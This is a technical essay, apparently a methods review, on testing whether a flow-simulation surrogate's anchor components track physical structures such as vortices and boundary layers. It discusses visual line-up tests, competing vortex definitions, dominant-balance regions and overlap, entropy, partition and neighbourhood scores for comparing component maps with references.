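The choice of decoys also determines what a correct pick means. If their bright patches are scattered across the channel, a correct pick may show only that the real map's patch is near the cylinder. A test of tracking needs decoys whose patches also lie in the near wake but brighten or move at different times from the real one. The panels would then have to show several moments.

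Decoys must go through the same selection as the real map. If the researchers chose the anchor because it looked best out of 64, each decoy should be the best-looking of 64 null maps. Buja and colleagues do this with data on 72 leukaemia patients and 3,571 genes. They project the data to separate the types of leukaemia as far as possible. With so many genes and so few patients, some separation would appear even if the types did not differ, so they make each decoy by shuffling the patients' labels and redoing the projection.

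Even with good decoys, a correct pick shows only that the map differs from the null model, not why. Numerical tests have the same weakness. In an example from Li and colleagues, a test for uneven spread rejected a plot whose actual fault was a curve. Asking viewers to explain their picks helps. The label "tracks vortex shedding" gains support if they say the patch follows the vortices, but not if they say its edge looked unusually sharp.

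### How well people judge maps

Neighbouring places on a map usually have similar values, so even an unremarkable map contains patches that catch the eye. Beecham, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *Map LineUps*, studied this with maps that colour each district by a single value. They measured clustering with a statistic called Moran's $I$:

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(z_i-\bar z)(z_j-\bar z)}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

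Here $z_i$ is the value in district $i$, $\bar z$ is the average over all $n$ districts, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when districts $i$ and $j$ are closer together. The statistic is close to 1 when similar values cluster strongly and close to 0 when their arrangement is random.

Beecham and colleagues object to decoys that scatter the values at random. Geographical data are almost never random, so rejecting that null model reveals little about the process behind a pattern. They recommend decoys with a realistic amount of clustering, which is good advice for flow maps too.

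An online experiment measured how large a difference in clustering people can see. Its 361 participants compared pairs of maps, each with about 50 districts, and chose the more clustered map. The next pair was more alike after a correct answer and less alike after a wrong one, so the pairs settled near the difference that a person could judge correctly about 75% of the time. The median difference was 0.19 for a regular grid, 0.23 for real districts of fairly similar size and 0.28 for districts of very uneven size. People could see smaller differences when the maps were already strongly clustered.

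These are large differences on a scale where most maps fall between 0 and 1. The thresholds also varied widely between viewers. For the most uneven districts, the amount of clustering explained 13% of the variation in thresholds, and adding the viewer's identity raised this to 51%. A panel of two or three experts could therefore give a result that depends mostly on who they are. The exact thresholds may not apply to a smooth field on 2,000 cells, and comparing a pair is easier than searching a line-up.

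Haider, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *Strategies for Detecting Difference in Map Line-up Tasks*, asked students to find the most clustered map in full line-ups of nine. The students gave 213 correct answers and 219 wrong ones. Guessing would have produced about 11% correct, but the researchers had set the difficulty to produce roughly 50%, so the overall score is weak evidence of ability. The range of individual scores, from 5 to 18 out of 24, is more informative. Confidence had no significant relationship with success.

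The students also explained their thinking aloud. They favoured large clusters in the middle of a map, and shapes that reminded them of something. In one line-up, most chose a decoy in which they saw a figure, such as a man with a stick. A bright patch behind a cylinder is just as recognisable to a fluid dynamicist, so an expert's confidence in the label is weak evidence that the label is right.

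Continuous fields look more like component maps than coloured districts do. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people judged line-ups of four such fields, using four different colour scales. Half of the line-ups had no odd one out, and viewers could answer that they saw no difference. Long and Kay could therefore separate a viewer's sensitivity from their general readiness to report a difference. They measured sensitivity as

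$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of line-ups with an odd one out in which the viewer picked a panel, and $F$ is the share without one in which the viewer picked a panel anyway. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. One participant had $H=0.75$ and $F=0.31$, giving a sensitivity of about 1.16. Someone who picked panels equally often in both cases would score 0.

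On average, people were most sensitive with a rainbow colour scale and least sensitive with shades of blue. Two participants had similar sensitivity with most of the scales, but one was much more willing than the other to report a difference. A study of component maps could deal with both problems by including some line-ups made entirely of decoys and repeating the test with another colour scale.

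### Line-ups judged by computer

A program can replace the human viewer. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) uses a vision model to estimate how far a residual plot departs from what a correct regression model would produce. The program scores the real plot and 19 null plots, and rejects the null hypothesis if the real plot has the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is again 1 in 20. Researchers can also use many more null plots than a person could view without tiring. With 999, the p-value could be as low as 0.001.

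This gives up some of the openness that made looking attractive. A vision model's score reflects the kinds of departure it learned to recognise, and a version for flow maps would need its own training examples. Someone would have to decide beforehand which of those examples counted as matches, whereas human viewers can decide after looking.

### Blinded ratings and the shortage of human tests

A line-up shows whether a map stands out, but not how well it fits its caption. Blinded expert rating could measure the fit. Researchers would mix maps of real components with null maps, remove the labels and ask fluid dynamicists to score how well each map matches a named structure, such as the vortices in the near wake. They could then report the percentage of real–null pairs in which the real map scores higher. A result of 50% would mean the experts could not tell the two kinds apart. If the experts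 rated all 64 anchors, the researchers also could not select the best-looking ones.

Few researchers test explanations on people at all. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had terms suggesting human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included such an evaluation.

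The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that mentioned its human study only in the main text. In response to doubts about their search, Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. Among the new methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share was one in five.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some just asked participants whether a method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with obvious mistakes. Blinded ratings make it harder to lead participants like this, because participants don't know which maps the researchers hope they'll favour.

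Suh and colleagues make an exception for scientific discovery. If a paper presents a principle that its model has revealed, experts can check the principle directly, and a wider user study is probably unnecessary. Researchers could likewise check an anchor's supposed vortex against the simulated flow if they first define a vortex without reference to the anchor.

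## What should count as the physical structure?

Fluid dynamicists have no agreed definition of a vortex. In *Defining Coherent Vortices Objectively from the Vorticity*, Haller, Hadjighasem and colleagues (2015) review more than a dozen proposals and find two recurring ideas, that a vortex is a region of concentrated rotation and that it is a body of fluid that stays together as it moves. Researchers have turned such ideas into dozens of detection algorithms, according to *Robust Reference Frame Extraction from Unsteady 2D Vector Fields* (2019). Anyone who scores a model component against vortices therefore has to choose a definition, and the score could depend on that choice.

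### Definitions that need one snapshot

The simplest definition of a vortex is a region where the magnitude of the vorticity, $\omega=\partial v/\partial x-\partial u/\partial y$, exceeds a threshold. Here $u$ and $v$ are the velocities along $x$ and $y$, and vorticity is twice the rate at which a small patch of fluid spins. The threshold is arbitrary, a weakness that *Reference map technique for Lagrangian exploration of coherent structures* (2024) notes in snapshot methods generally.

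Vorticity also doesn't distinguish swirling from shearing. The steep change in speed across a cylinder's boundary layer produces strong vorticity even though the fluid there isn't swirling. A threshold low enough to include the vortices in the wake would also include the boundary layer, which Kumar and colleagues assign to a different anchor.

The Okubo–Weiss criterion deals with this by subtracting vorticity from strain, the rate at which the flow deforms a patch of fluid:

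$$\mathrm{OW}=s^2-\omega^2,\qquad s^2=\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial v}{\partial y}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}\right)^2 .$$

Where $\mathrm{OW}$ is negative, rotation outweighs deformation and the point counts as part of a vortex. Fluid that turns like a solid disc at rate $\Omega$ has $u=-\Omega y$ and $v=\Omega x$. Its vorticity is $2\Omega$ and its strain is zero, so $\mathrm{OW}=-4\Omega^2$ and the whole disc is a vortex. A simple shear with $u=\gamma y$ and $v=0$ has vorticity $-\gamma$ and strain $\gamma$, so $\mathrm{OW}=0$ and the flow contains no vortex, even though it has vorticity everywhere.

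Two other popular criteria are $Q$, which also compares rotation with strain, and $\lambda_2$, which is based on the low pressure that rotation creates. In a two-dimensional incompressible flow, $Q$ equals $-\mathrm{OW}/4$. All three criteria mark the same regions in such a flow, as Pedergnana and Kogelbauer (2025) note in *Objective detection of coherent vortices from instantaneous flow data*, so the choice among them makes no difference for Courant's cylinder flow. It could matter in a three-dimensional wake.

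### Dependence on the observer

Suppose an observer watches the spinning disc from a platform that turns with it. The fluid appears to be at rest, so the vorticity is zero, $\mathrm{OW}$ is zero and the vortex has gone. In general, an observer turning at rate $R$ sees the same strain but a vorticity lower by $2R$:

$$\mathrm{OW}'=s^2-(\omega-2R)^2 .$$

The change can also create vortices. For an observer rotating at $R=\gamma/2$, the simple shear has $\mathrm{OW}'=-3\gamma^2$, so it now counts as a vortex.

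Haller and colleagues argue that a body of fluid either holds together or doesn't, whoever is watching, so a definition of a vortex should give the same answer to every observer, however they move or turn. Definitions with this property are called objective. Their example of what goes wrong without it is

$$u=x\sin 4t+y(2+\cos 4t),\qquad v=x(\cos 4t-2)-y\sin 4t .$$

Here $\omega=-4$ and $s^2=4$ at every point and time, so $\mathrm{OW}=-12$ and the flow appears to be a strong vortex. But the directions in which it stretches the fluid turn at a rate of $-2$. An observer turning with them measures zero vorticity and $\mathrm{OW}'=+4$. In that observer's frame, the flow is a steady saddle, which stretches fluid along one line and squeezes it along another. Typical distances between parcels grow as $e^{t}$, or about 20-fold in three units of time. The flow satisfies the ordinary equations of motion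 in a non-rotating frame, so the mistake doesn't depend on choosing an unusual frame.

Uniform motion of the observer does not cause this problem, because it leaves velocity gradients unchanged. Engineers also have an obvious frame to use, the one in which the cylinder and channel walls are at rest. The choice is less obvious for weather and ocean models, since they describe winds and currents relative to a rotating planet.

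Several groups have tried to repair the snapshot criteria. *Vortex Criteria can be Objectivized by Unsteadiness Minimization* (2021) defends existing repairs against an objection from Haller. Pedergnana and Kogelbauer fit a single matrix to the change in strain over time, subtract it from the velocity gradient, and compute $Q$ from the remainder. In the wake of a heated cylinder, their version followed the motion of fluid parcels better than the original $Q$, which marked many spurious vortices. But they judged this by eye, and they acknowledge that no definition from first principles exists for that flow. The user must also choose the size of the region used to fit the matrix, and too large a region gives the wrong answer in one of their test flows.

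### Definitions that follow the fluid

Lagrangian methods track parcels of fluid over a time interval instead of examining velocities at one moment. One common quantity is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

$$\mathrm{FTLE}=\frac{1}{T}\ln\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the flow stretches a tiny patch during time $T$. It equals 1 in the saddle flow above. Ridges of high values tend to separate bodies of fluid that go different ways, but they don't give a vortex a sharp edge.

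Haller and colleagues proposed a measure that does, the Lagrangian-averaged vorticity deviation (LAVD):

$$\mathrm{LAVD}(x_0)=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\big|\omega(x(t),t)-\bar\omega(t)\big|\,dt .$$

The Lagrangian-averaged vorticity deviation (LAVD) is the difference between a parcel's vorticity and the domain average, $\bar\omega$, added up along the path of the parcel that starts at $x_0$. Rotating the observer's frame shifts both vorticities by the same amount, so LAVD doesn't change. A vortex is a set of nested closed contours of LAVD whose values fall from the centre outwards, and its edge is the outermost convex contour.

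Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection*, applied twelve methods to three flows. To decide which structures were real, they moved the fluid in each candidate region forward in time and checked whether it stayed together or spread into long filaments. One flow was a model of an atmospheric jet flanked by six vortices. Five of the methods show how widely the results varied:

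| Method | What it looks for | Vortices identified, out of six | Central jet identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVD | Fluid with the same accumulated rotation | 6 | No |
| Spectral clustering | Parcels that stay close together | 6 | Not in its main output |
| Geodesic | Closed boundaries that stretch evenly | 3 | Yes |
| Transfer operator | Regions that exchange little fluid | 0 in its main output | Yes |
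| Shape coherence | Boundaries that keep their shape | 0 | No |

Some of this variation reflects different aims, since LAVD isn't meant to detect jets. But the geodesic method is meant to find vortices, and it missed three that stayed together when the researchers tracked them. The methods agreed much better on Jupiter's Great Red Spot, where LAVD, spectral clustering and the geodesic method drew nearly the same boundary. Three of the researchers had helped develop LAVD, and the team chose every method's settings, though they say they aimed for the most favourable result for each.

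They also plotted arbitrary quantities carried along by the flow, like dye. These plots revealed structures about as well as the less rigorous Lagrangian methods did, because vortices and jets affect the distribution of anything the fluid carries. Similarly, a component of a surrogate that merely follows some transported quantity could produce a convincing picture of a vortex without representing vortices in particular.

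Lagrangian references need closely spaced data. The incoming flow moves about 1.3 cylinder diameters between Courant's frames, so researchers would do better to track parcels in the original simulation, if they have kept its smaller time steps.

### Regions taken from the governing equations

The equations of motion offer a different kind of reference. At each point in a flow, several terms must sum to zero: the local acceleration, the transport of momentum by the flow (advection), the pressure gradient and the viscous force. Often two or three of these terms nearly cancel and the rest are negligible, which is called dominant balance.

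In *Learning dominant physical processes with data-driven balance models*, Callaham, Koch and colleagues (2020) automated the search for such regions. They compute every term at every point, so each point has a short list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups points with similar lists, and a second algorithm identifies which terms are active in each group. They then merge groups with the same active terms into one region.

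One of their examples is a cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 100, close to the one Courant models. Viscosity, pressure and advection balance near the cylinder, while viscosity is negligible in the far wake. The anchor labelled as the boundary layer could be properly tested by checking whether it follows the viscous region as the Reynolds number changes. Doubling the Reynolds number makes the boundary layer about 30% thinner relative to the cylinder's diameter but doesn't change distance from the wall, so the anchor should shrink if it tracks the viscous region but not if it tracks distance.

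Callaham and colleagues point out that the regions depend on the form of the equation. The same flow also obeys a vorticity equation with no pressure term, so regions found with that equation cannot involve a pressure balance. The regions can also depend on the observer's motion. Someone drifting downstream with the vortices sees less local acceleration and a different amount of advection, although the sum of the two is unchanged.

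Computing the terms requires differentiating the data, which magnifies small errors. Ahnert, Lagemann and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Dominant Balance for Robust Identification of Dynamically Consistent Fluid Flow Structure*, avoid most of this by multiplying each term by a smooth function $\phi$ that vanishes outside a small area, and integrating by parts:

$$\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\phi\,dA=-\int f\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial y}\,dA .$$

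The derivative now falls on $\phi$, which is known exactly. In tests on a boundary layer with added noise, the older method mislabelled over 30% of the terms at a noise level of 5%, while the new one mislabelled less than 3% even when the noise was as strong as the signal. The difference would matter to anyone computing reference regions from a surrogate's own predictions, which are slightly wrong.

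### Scoring a partition without a reference picture

Kaiser, Saenz and colleagues (2021), in *Objective discovery of dominant dynamical processes with intelligible machine learning*, proposed a score for how well a division into regions captures dominant balances. For each point, someone proposes which terms to keep. Divide the size of every term by that of the smallest. Let $a$ and $c$ be the smallest and largest terms kept, and $b$ the largest term neglected. The score at that point is

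$$M=\frac{\Gamma}{1+\log_{10}(c/a)},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{\log_{10}(a-b)}{\log_{10}(a+b)} ,$$

with $\Gamma$ set to zero if it is negative or if $b\ge a$. The numerator rewards a wide gap between the kept and neglected terms, and the denominator penalises large differences among the kept ones. If the terms are 100, −99 and −1 and we keep the first two, the score is 0.99. For 6, −5 and −1 it is 0.72, and for 3, −2 and −1 it is zero. The overall score is the average over the domain, weighted by area.

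A researcher could apply this to Courant's map of highest-weighted anchors by finding the best set of terms for each anchor's region, without having to define a vortex. But splitting a region in two can never lower its best average score, since both halves can keep the original terms. This gives a division into 64 regions an advantage over a division into five, so it is fairer to compare it with other divisions into 64.

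Two different maps can also both score highly. Kaiser and colleagues divided the world's oceans with two clustering algorithms, which scored 0.90 and 0.87 but produced considerably different maps. They prefer the higher-scoring map, which also agrees better with earlier work.

### How disagreement between references limits a score

Even a perfectly round, isolated vortex has no single edge. Its size depends on the criterion and, as with an anchor's bright patch, on the threshold. If vorticity falls with distance $r$ from the centre as $e^{-r^2/a^2}$, a threshold at half the peak puts the edge at $0.83a$, while the Okubo–Weiss edge is at $1.12a$, where the fluid circles fastest. The two discs have an IoU (shared area divided by combined area) of only 0.55, although both definitions give one vortex with the same centre.

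A component $C$ can match one of two such references, $A$ and $B$, perfectly, but not both. Because $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ obeys the same triangle inequality as distances do,

$$\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(C,A)+\mathrm{IoU}(C,B)}{2}\le\frac{1+\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)}{2} .$$

With the two discs, no component can average more than 0.78. If one component scores 0.60 and another 0.70 against one definition, their order might reverse under the other. Researchers should report scores against several accepted definitions and choose those definitions before seeing the maps, so that they can't keep only the one that favours the anchor they prefer.

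References can disagree even when they use the same definition. Ahnert and colleagues applied their method to a simulation and a laboratory experiment of the same flow through a wavy channel. They describe the two sets of regions as "nearly identical", but the IoU was 0.524, up from 0.376 with the older method. The experiment had no pressure measurements, which may explain part of the disagreement. If two references for a single region had an IoU of 0.524, a component's IoU with them could average at most 0.76.

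Human labels have the same limitation. MacMillan and Ouellette compared GraphCast's features with maps of tropical cyclones that volunteers and experts had marked in a crowdsourcing project. Their best feature had an F1 score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the areas) of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. How close 0.48 is to the best possible score depends on how well labellers agree. Suppose one labeller draws each storm as a disc of radius 300 km and another uses 400 km. A feature active only in the inner 200 km of every storm would detect them all but score 0.62 against the first labeller and 0.40 against the second. Having several people label the same images would show how much of a low score comes from the labels.

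Some references are less open to dispute. MacMillan and Ouellette also found two features that seem to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, and they compared these features with a published ice index. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so the index is independent of the model's own variables. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that the match is only a correlation.

### Planted structure

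In synthetic data, researchers know the physical structure because they built it in. Kaiser and colleagues created a square domain with eight equation terms. In one half, four terms were about a hundred times larger than the rest, and in the other half, the other four dominated. They combined two clustering algorithms with two ways of choosing terms, and every combination they tried recovered the two halves with a score of 0.996. They warn that results may depend more on the algorithm where one regime changes gradually into another, as in most real flows.

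A similar test would train a surrogate on flows made from vortices with known centres, sizes and paths. The centres are a better reference than the edges, because even a constructed vortex has no unique edge if its vorticity falls off smoothly. These flows can also be used to test the metrics. Success on these flows would not show that a surrogate trained on real flows had learned the same kind of component.

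### Structure that no definition captures

A low score might reflect the limits of human definitions, since the network may have found a useful way to divide the flow that nobody has named. This is plausible, given how much the existing definitions disagree. MacMillan and Ouellette note that even what counts as a "feature" of a dynamical system is disputed, with rival definitions based on transport, compressibility and predictability. In Walrus, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found groups of features that played similar roles in several simulations, but the groups did so only intermittently and did not match standard physical decompositions. They ask how to tell when an unfamiliar representation is informative and when it is merely effective.

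A low score alone doesn't show that a component tracks an undiscovered phenomenon, because a component that tracks nothing physical would also score low. For example, GraphCast has features that activate on the pattern of the model's computational mesh and are often unrelated to the weather. These features match no meteorological definition, but they come from the architecture rather than from an undiscovered phenomenon. Shifting the mesh relative to the weather would identify them, since they should move with the mesh.

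Ahnert and colleagues provide better evidence. In the trough of the wavy channel, they found a small region that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously identified as distinct. The region lies near the place where separated flow reattaches, and they describe it physically as a balance between the transport of momentum towards or away from the wall and a gradient in turbulent stress. It appeared in both the simulation and the experiment, and it persisted when they changed the width of $\phi$, restarted the clustering from random values and slightly altered the rule for choosing active terms.

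A claim that an anchor has found new structure would need at least as much. Its proponents would have to describe the structure in terms of the flow, precisely enough for someone without access to Courant to find it in a new simulation. Otherwise, any mismatch between the anchor and known structures could be presented as a discovery. The description would become the reference, and the anchor would have to match it in simulations that weren't used to write it. The structure should also help explain or predict something that vortices and boundary layers don't, such as where the forecast error will grow.

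## How can a claim about dividing space be measured?

Kumar and colleagues base the claim that Courant divides space on two pictures: the map of highest-weighted anchors and the plots of the eight strongest contributions. They describe these contributions as "predominantly spatially compact and mutually disjoint". Compactness, disjointness and contiguity all have numerical definitions, so anyone with the trained model could test these descriptions on all 64 anchors.

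Part of the answer follows from the architecture, which makes the weights sum to one and favours contiguous regions in the map of highest weights. Within one attention head, the score of anchor $k$ at position $x$ is a dot product $q(x)\cdot\kappa_k$, where $q$ is a smooth function of position and $\kappa_k$ is a vector computed from the anchor. Neighbouring points have nearly the same $q(x)$, so the same anchor usually has the highest weight at each of them, and the map shows patches rather than speckle.

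A much simpler rule gives a similar map. Suppose we assign each point to the nearest of the 64 anchor points $p_k$. Since

$$|x-p_k|^2=|x|^2-2x\cdot p_k+|p_k|^2$$

and $|x|^2$ is the same for every anchor, the nearest anchor is the one with the largest value of $2x\cdot p_k-|p_k|^2$. This is again the largest of several smooth functions of position. Every region is a compact polygon in one piece, unless the cylinder happens to cut it in two. The rule uses only the points that Courant picks from the mesh before training, and no information about velocity.

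The nearest-anchor partition is therefore one fair comparison for Courant's map, and the same network with untrained weights is another. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version whose latent vectors start without an anchor point, and its error on the cylinder flow was 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the standard version. Measuring how compact this version's maps are would show how much of the standard version's compactness comes from anchoring.

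### Measures that need no reference

The effective number of cells describes how widely a component spreads. If $a_i\ge 0$ is the component's strength in cell $i$, then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The effective number of cells equals 1 if a single cell holds everything and $n$ if $n$ cells have equal shares. Meshes usually have smaller cells near a solid surface, so counting cells would make a patch beside the cylinder look larger than it is. Multiplying each term in both sums by the cell's area gives an effective area instead.

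A low effective number of cells can hide a long tail. Suppose an anchor's contribution has energy (squared size) of 10 in one cell and 0.1 in each of 90 others. The total energy is 19 and the sum of the squared energies is 100.9, so $N_{\mathrm{eff}}=361/100.9\approx 3.6$. Yet 47% of the energy is outside the main cell, and it takes 72 cells to account for 90% of the total. Reporting this 90% cell count alongside $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ avoids the problem.

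For Courant, the attention weights are a safer input than the decoded contributions, because the contributions depend on how the model splits the prediction between the offset and the anchors.

Another question is how many anchors share each point. The entropy of the assignment at $x$ is

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k(x)\ln w_k(x),$$

which runs from 0, when one anchor has all the weight, to $\ln 64\approx 4.16$, when all 64 have equal weight. Its exponential, $e^{H}$, is another kind of effective number, more sensitive to small weights. Suppose the leading anchor has a weight of 0.5. If one other anchor has the rest, $e^{H}=2$. If the other 63 share it equally, $e^{H}\approx 16$. The map of highest weights would be the same in both cases. Each of Courant's three heads has its own weights and can have its own winner, so researchers should measure each head separately and state how they combined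 the heads in any map.

Low entropy is also possible when nothing has been divided, because one anchor could have all the weight at every point. To rule this out, let $\bar w$ be the anchors' average weights over the domain, and compute

$$I=H(\bar w)-\overline{H(x)},$$

where the bar over $H(x)$ means an average over the domain. This is the mutual information between position and anchor, or how much knowing the position narrows down the anchor. It is zero if one anchor dominates everywhere and also if all anchors share every point equally.

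The overlap between two anchors can be measured by scaling each anchor's map to sum to one, taking the smaller of the two values in each cell, and adding up those smaller values. The result is 0 if the anchors are disjoint, meaning their maps have no cell in common, and 1 if the maps are identical. For example, if one map puts half its weight in each of cells A and B, and the other puts half in each of B and C, the overlap is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show eight of the 64 anchors, which cover only 28 of the 2,016 possible pairs.

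Contiguity can be measured by counting each region's connected pieces. A few stray cells can inflate the count, so it helps to also report the share of each region's area in its largest piece. A component that follows physical state, as Transolver's slices are meant to, can be active in several places at once, so more pieces are not always worse.

The table applies these measures to two sets of weights that contain no information about the flow, on a mesh of 2,000 equal cells.

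| Measure | Weight of 1/64 everywhere | Nearest-anchor partition |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of cells per anchor | 2,000 | About 31 |
| Entropy at each point | 4.16 | 0 |
| Mutual information between position and anchor | 0 | Up to 4.16 |
| Overlap between two anchors | 1 | 0 |
| Connected pieces per region | No regions | 1 |

The nearest-anchor partition gets an ideal or nearly ideal score on every row, so good scores for Courant would not show that its division follows the flow.

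Real data show the same problem. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel of land. They measured how quickly each feature's activation $z$ changes with distance $h$, using the semivariance

$$\gamma(h)=\frac{1}{2|P_h|}\sum_{(s,s')\in P_h}\big(z(s)-z(s')\big)^2,$$

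where $P_h$ is the set of pixel pairs a distance $h$ apart. A feature's correlation length is the distance at which $\gamma$ reaches 63% of the feature's overall variance. The median was 1,240 km for AlphaEarth's own 64 dimensions but only 20 to 33 km for sparse autoencoder features.

That result doesn't show that the autoencoder had found local structure, because Benson and colleagues also got a median of 23 km from an autoencoder whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values. The features looked local because only a few could be active at once. Training the directions did improve reconstruction, cutting the unexplained variance from 22% to 2.7%.

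### Measures against a reference

Suppose a researcher has chosen a reference structure, such as the outline of a vortex, and a threshold that turns the component's map into a region. Precision is the share of the component's region that lies inside the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the component covers. F1, twice the shared area over the sum of the two areas, combines precision and recall. It also determines IoU:

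$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

The two scores therefore always rank regions in the same order, and reporting both adds nothing.

If the component covers 25 cells of a 100-cell grid and the vortex covers 20, with 15 in common, then precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, F1 is 0.67 and IoU is 0.50. Accuracy, the share of cells on which the two maps agree, is 85%. But a component that was never active would score 80%, so accuracy is a poor measure for structures that fill a small part of the domain.

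If the component's 25 cells were in random places, they would share five with the vortex on average, for an F1 of 0.22. In general, if the regions cover fractions $c$ and $r$ of the domain, the average F1 by chance is

$$\frac{2cr}{c+r}.$$

For two regions of 80 cells each, the chance level is 0.80. They have to share at least 60 cells, so they cannot score below 0.75. An F1 of 0.67 between small regions can therefore be much better evidence than 0.80 between large ones. Lowering the threshold on an anchor's map enlarges its region and raises the chance level, so researchers should report both areas along with the score. This formula gives only the average chance score, and scores for smooth regions vary much more widely around it than scores for random cells.

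Weather forecasters have long used the same measures under other names. In the online guide *Forecast verification*, recall is the "probability of detection", precision the "success ratio" and IoU the "threat score". The guide also gives a version of the threat score that removes the expected number of chance hits:

$$\mathrm{ETS}=\frac{\text{hits}-\text{chance hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}-\text{chance hits}}.$$

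For the vortex on the grid, this equitable threat score is $(15-5)/(30-5)=0.40$, down from 0.50. For the two random regions of 80 cells, it averages zero. The guide's example is a year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses and 38 false alarms, which scores 0.57 before the correction and 0.44 after.

An alternative that needs no activation threshold is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the component is more active at a random point inside the structure than at a random point outside it. Benson and colleagues counted a feature as aligned with a land-cover class if its AUROC was at least 0.65, or at most 0.35 for features that are inactive on the class. In one of their autoencoders, 88% of the active features aligned with at most one of 20 groups of classes, while a typical AlphaEarth dimension aligned with 12.

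The figure for the random directions was again almost the same, at 89%. A feature that is zero at most pixels must be active on at least 30% of a group's pixels to reach 0.65, and the average feature was active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most features therefore aligned with no group. That also counts as "at most one" match, so a high share of such features can mean that the features rarely match anything.

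### Comparing two whole partitions

F1 scores one component at a time. If the claim is that 64 anchors together divide the channel along physical lines, the comparison should be between two partitions. The Rand index is the share of pairs of cells on which the partitions agree, either by putting both cells in the same region or by separating them. Agreement is common by chance, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the expected amount. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a region in both partitions, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ the numbers that share a region in each partition alone. With $n$ cells,

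$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(S_A+S_B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_A S_B}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones with the same region sizes. If each partition in the 100-cell example divides the cells into a structure and everything else, the Rand index is 0.74 but the ARI is 0.44.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing a cell's region in one partition reveals about its region in the other:

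$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(A,B)-E[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(A)+H(B)\big)-E[I]}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the region sizes, $I$ is the mutual information and $E[I]$ is its average for random partitions with regions of the same sizes.

Both scores penalise a difference in the number of regions, which is a serious problem for Courant. Suppose fluid dynamicists divide the channel into four equal regions, and each contains exactly 16 of the anchors' 64 equal regions. No anchor crosses a physical boundary, yet the ARI is only about 0.09. With 2,000 cells, the AMI is about 0.49. If the claim is that anchors don't cross physical boundaries, a better measure is $I(A,B)/H(B)$, where $A$ is the anchor partition and $B$ is the physical one. In this example it equals 1.

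But that measure favours partitions with many small regions, since small regions seldom cross a boundary. The nearest-anchor partition has the same number of regions as Courant's map, so the difference between their scores would be more informative than either score alone. Benson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for three features that seemed to divide woodland into tropical, dry and northern types, in agreement with maps of climate and vegetation. Random compact subdivisions of forest agreed with those maps about as well.

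### Scores that tolerate small displacements

A component could follow a vortex but always sit half a diameter downstream. Overlap scores penalize this offset heavily. A patch the same size as the vortex but just beside it has an F1 of zero, the same as a patch at the far end of the channel.

Forecasters call a related problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a rainstorm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for predicting rain where none fell and again for missing the rain that did fall, while a forecast of no rain is penalized only once. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, shows how this kind of scoring favors blurred forecasts. If a forecast has a positive correlation $r$ with the observations, its squared error is smallest when its variability is $r$ times the real variability. At a correlation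 of 0.5, halving the contrast of a map with realistic variability improves its score.

People looking at the two maps would see that the storm was only slightly misplaced. *Forecast verification* calls such "eyeball" checks one of the oldest and best methods, but warns that they are "very prone to individual, subjective biases of interpretation". Forecasters have developed several repeatable scores that give credit for near misses.

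The fractions skill score compares neighbourhoods instead of single cells. Around each cell, the researcher draws a square window and computes the fraction of it that each region covers, $f_i$ for the component and $o_i$ for the reference. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, give the score as

$$\mathrm{FSS}=\frac{2\sum_i f_i o_i}{\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_i o_i^2}.$$

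With a window of one cell, every fraction is 0 or 1 and the score equals F1. For two narrow bands a distance $d$ apart, a window of width $w\ge d$ gives a score of $1-d/w$. Bands four cells apart therefore score 0 with a window of one cell, 0.20 with five and 0.56 with nine. Plotting the score against the window width shows how far out of place the component is.

Wide windows make almost any two maps look alike, so the score has to be compared with a chance level. Under a common rule, a forecast is useful if it scores above $(1+m)/2$, where $m$ is the fraction of the domain that the event covers. Antonio and Aitchison instead derive the score of a forecast that scatters the event at random over the same fraction of the domain. This score is $m$ for a one-cell window and rises as the window grows.

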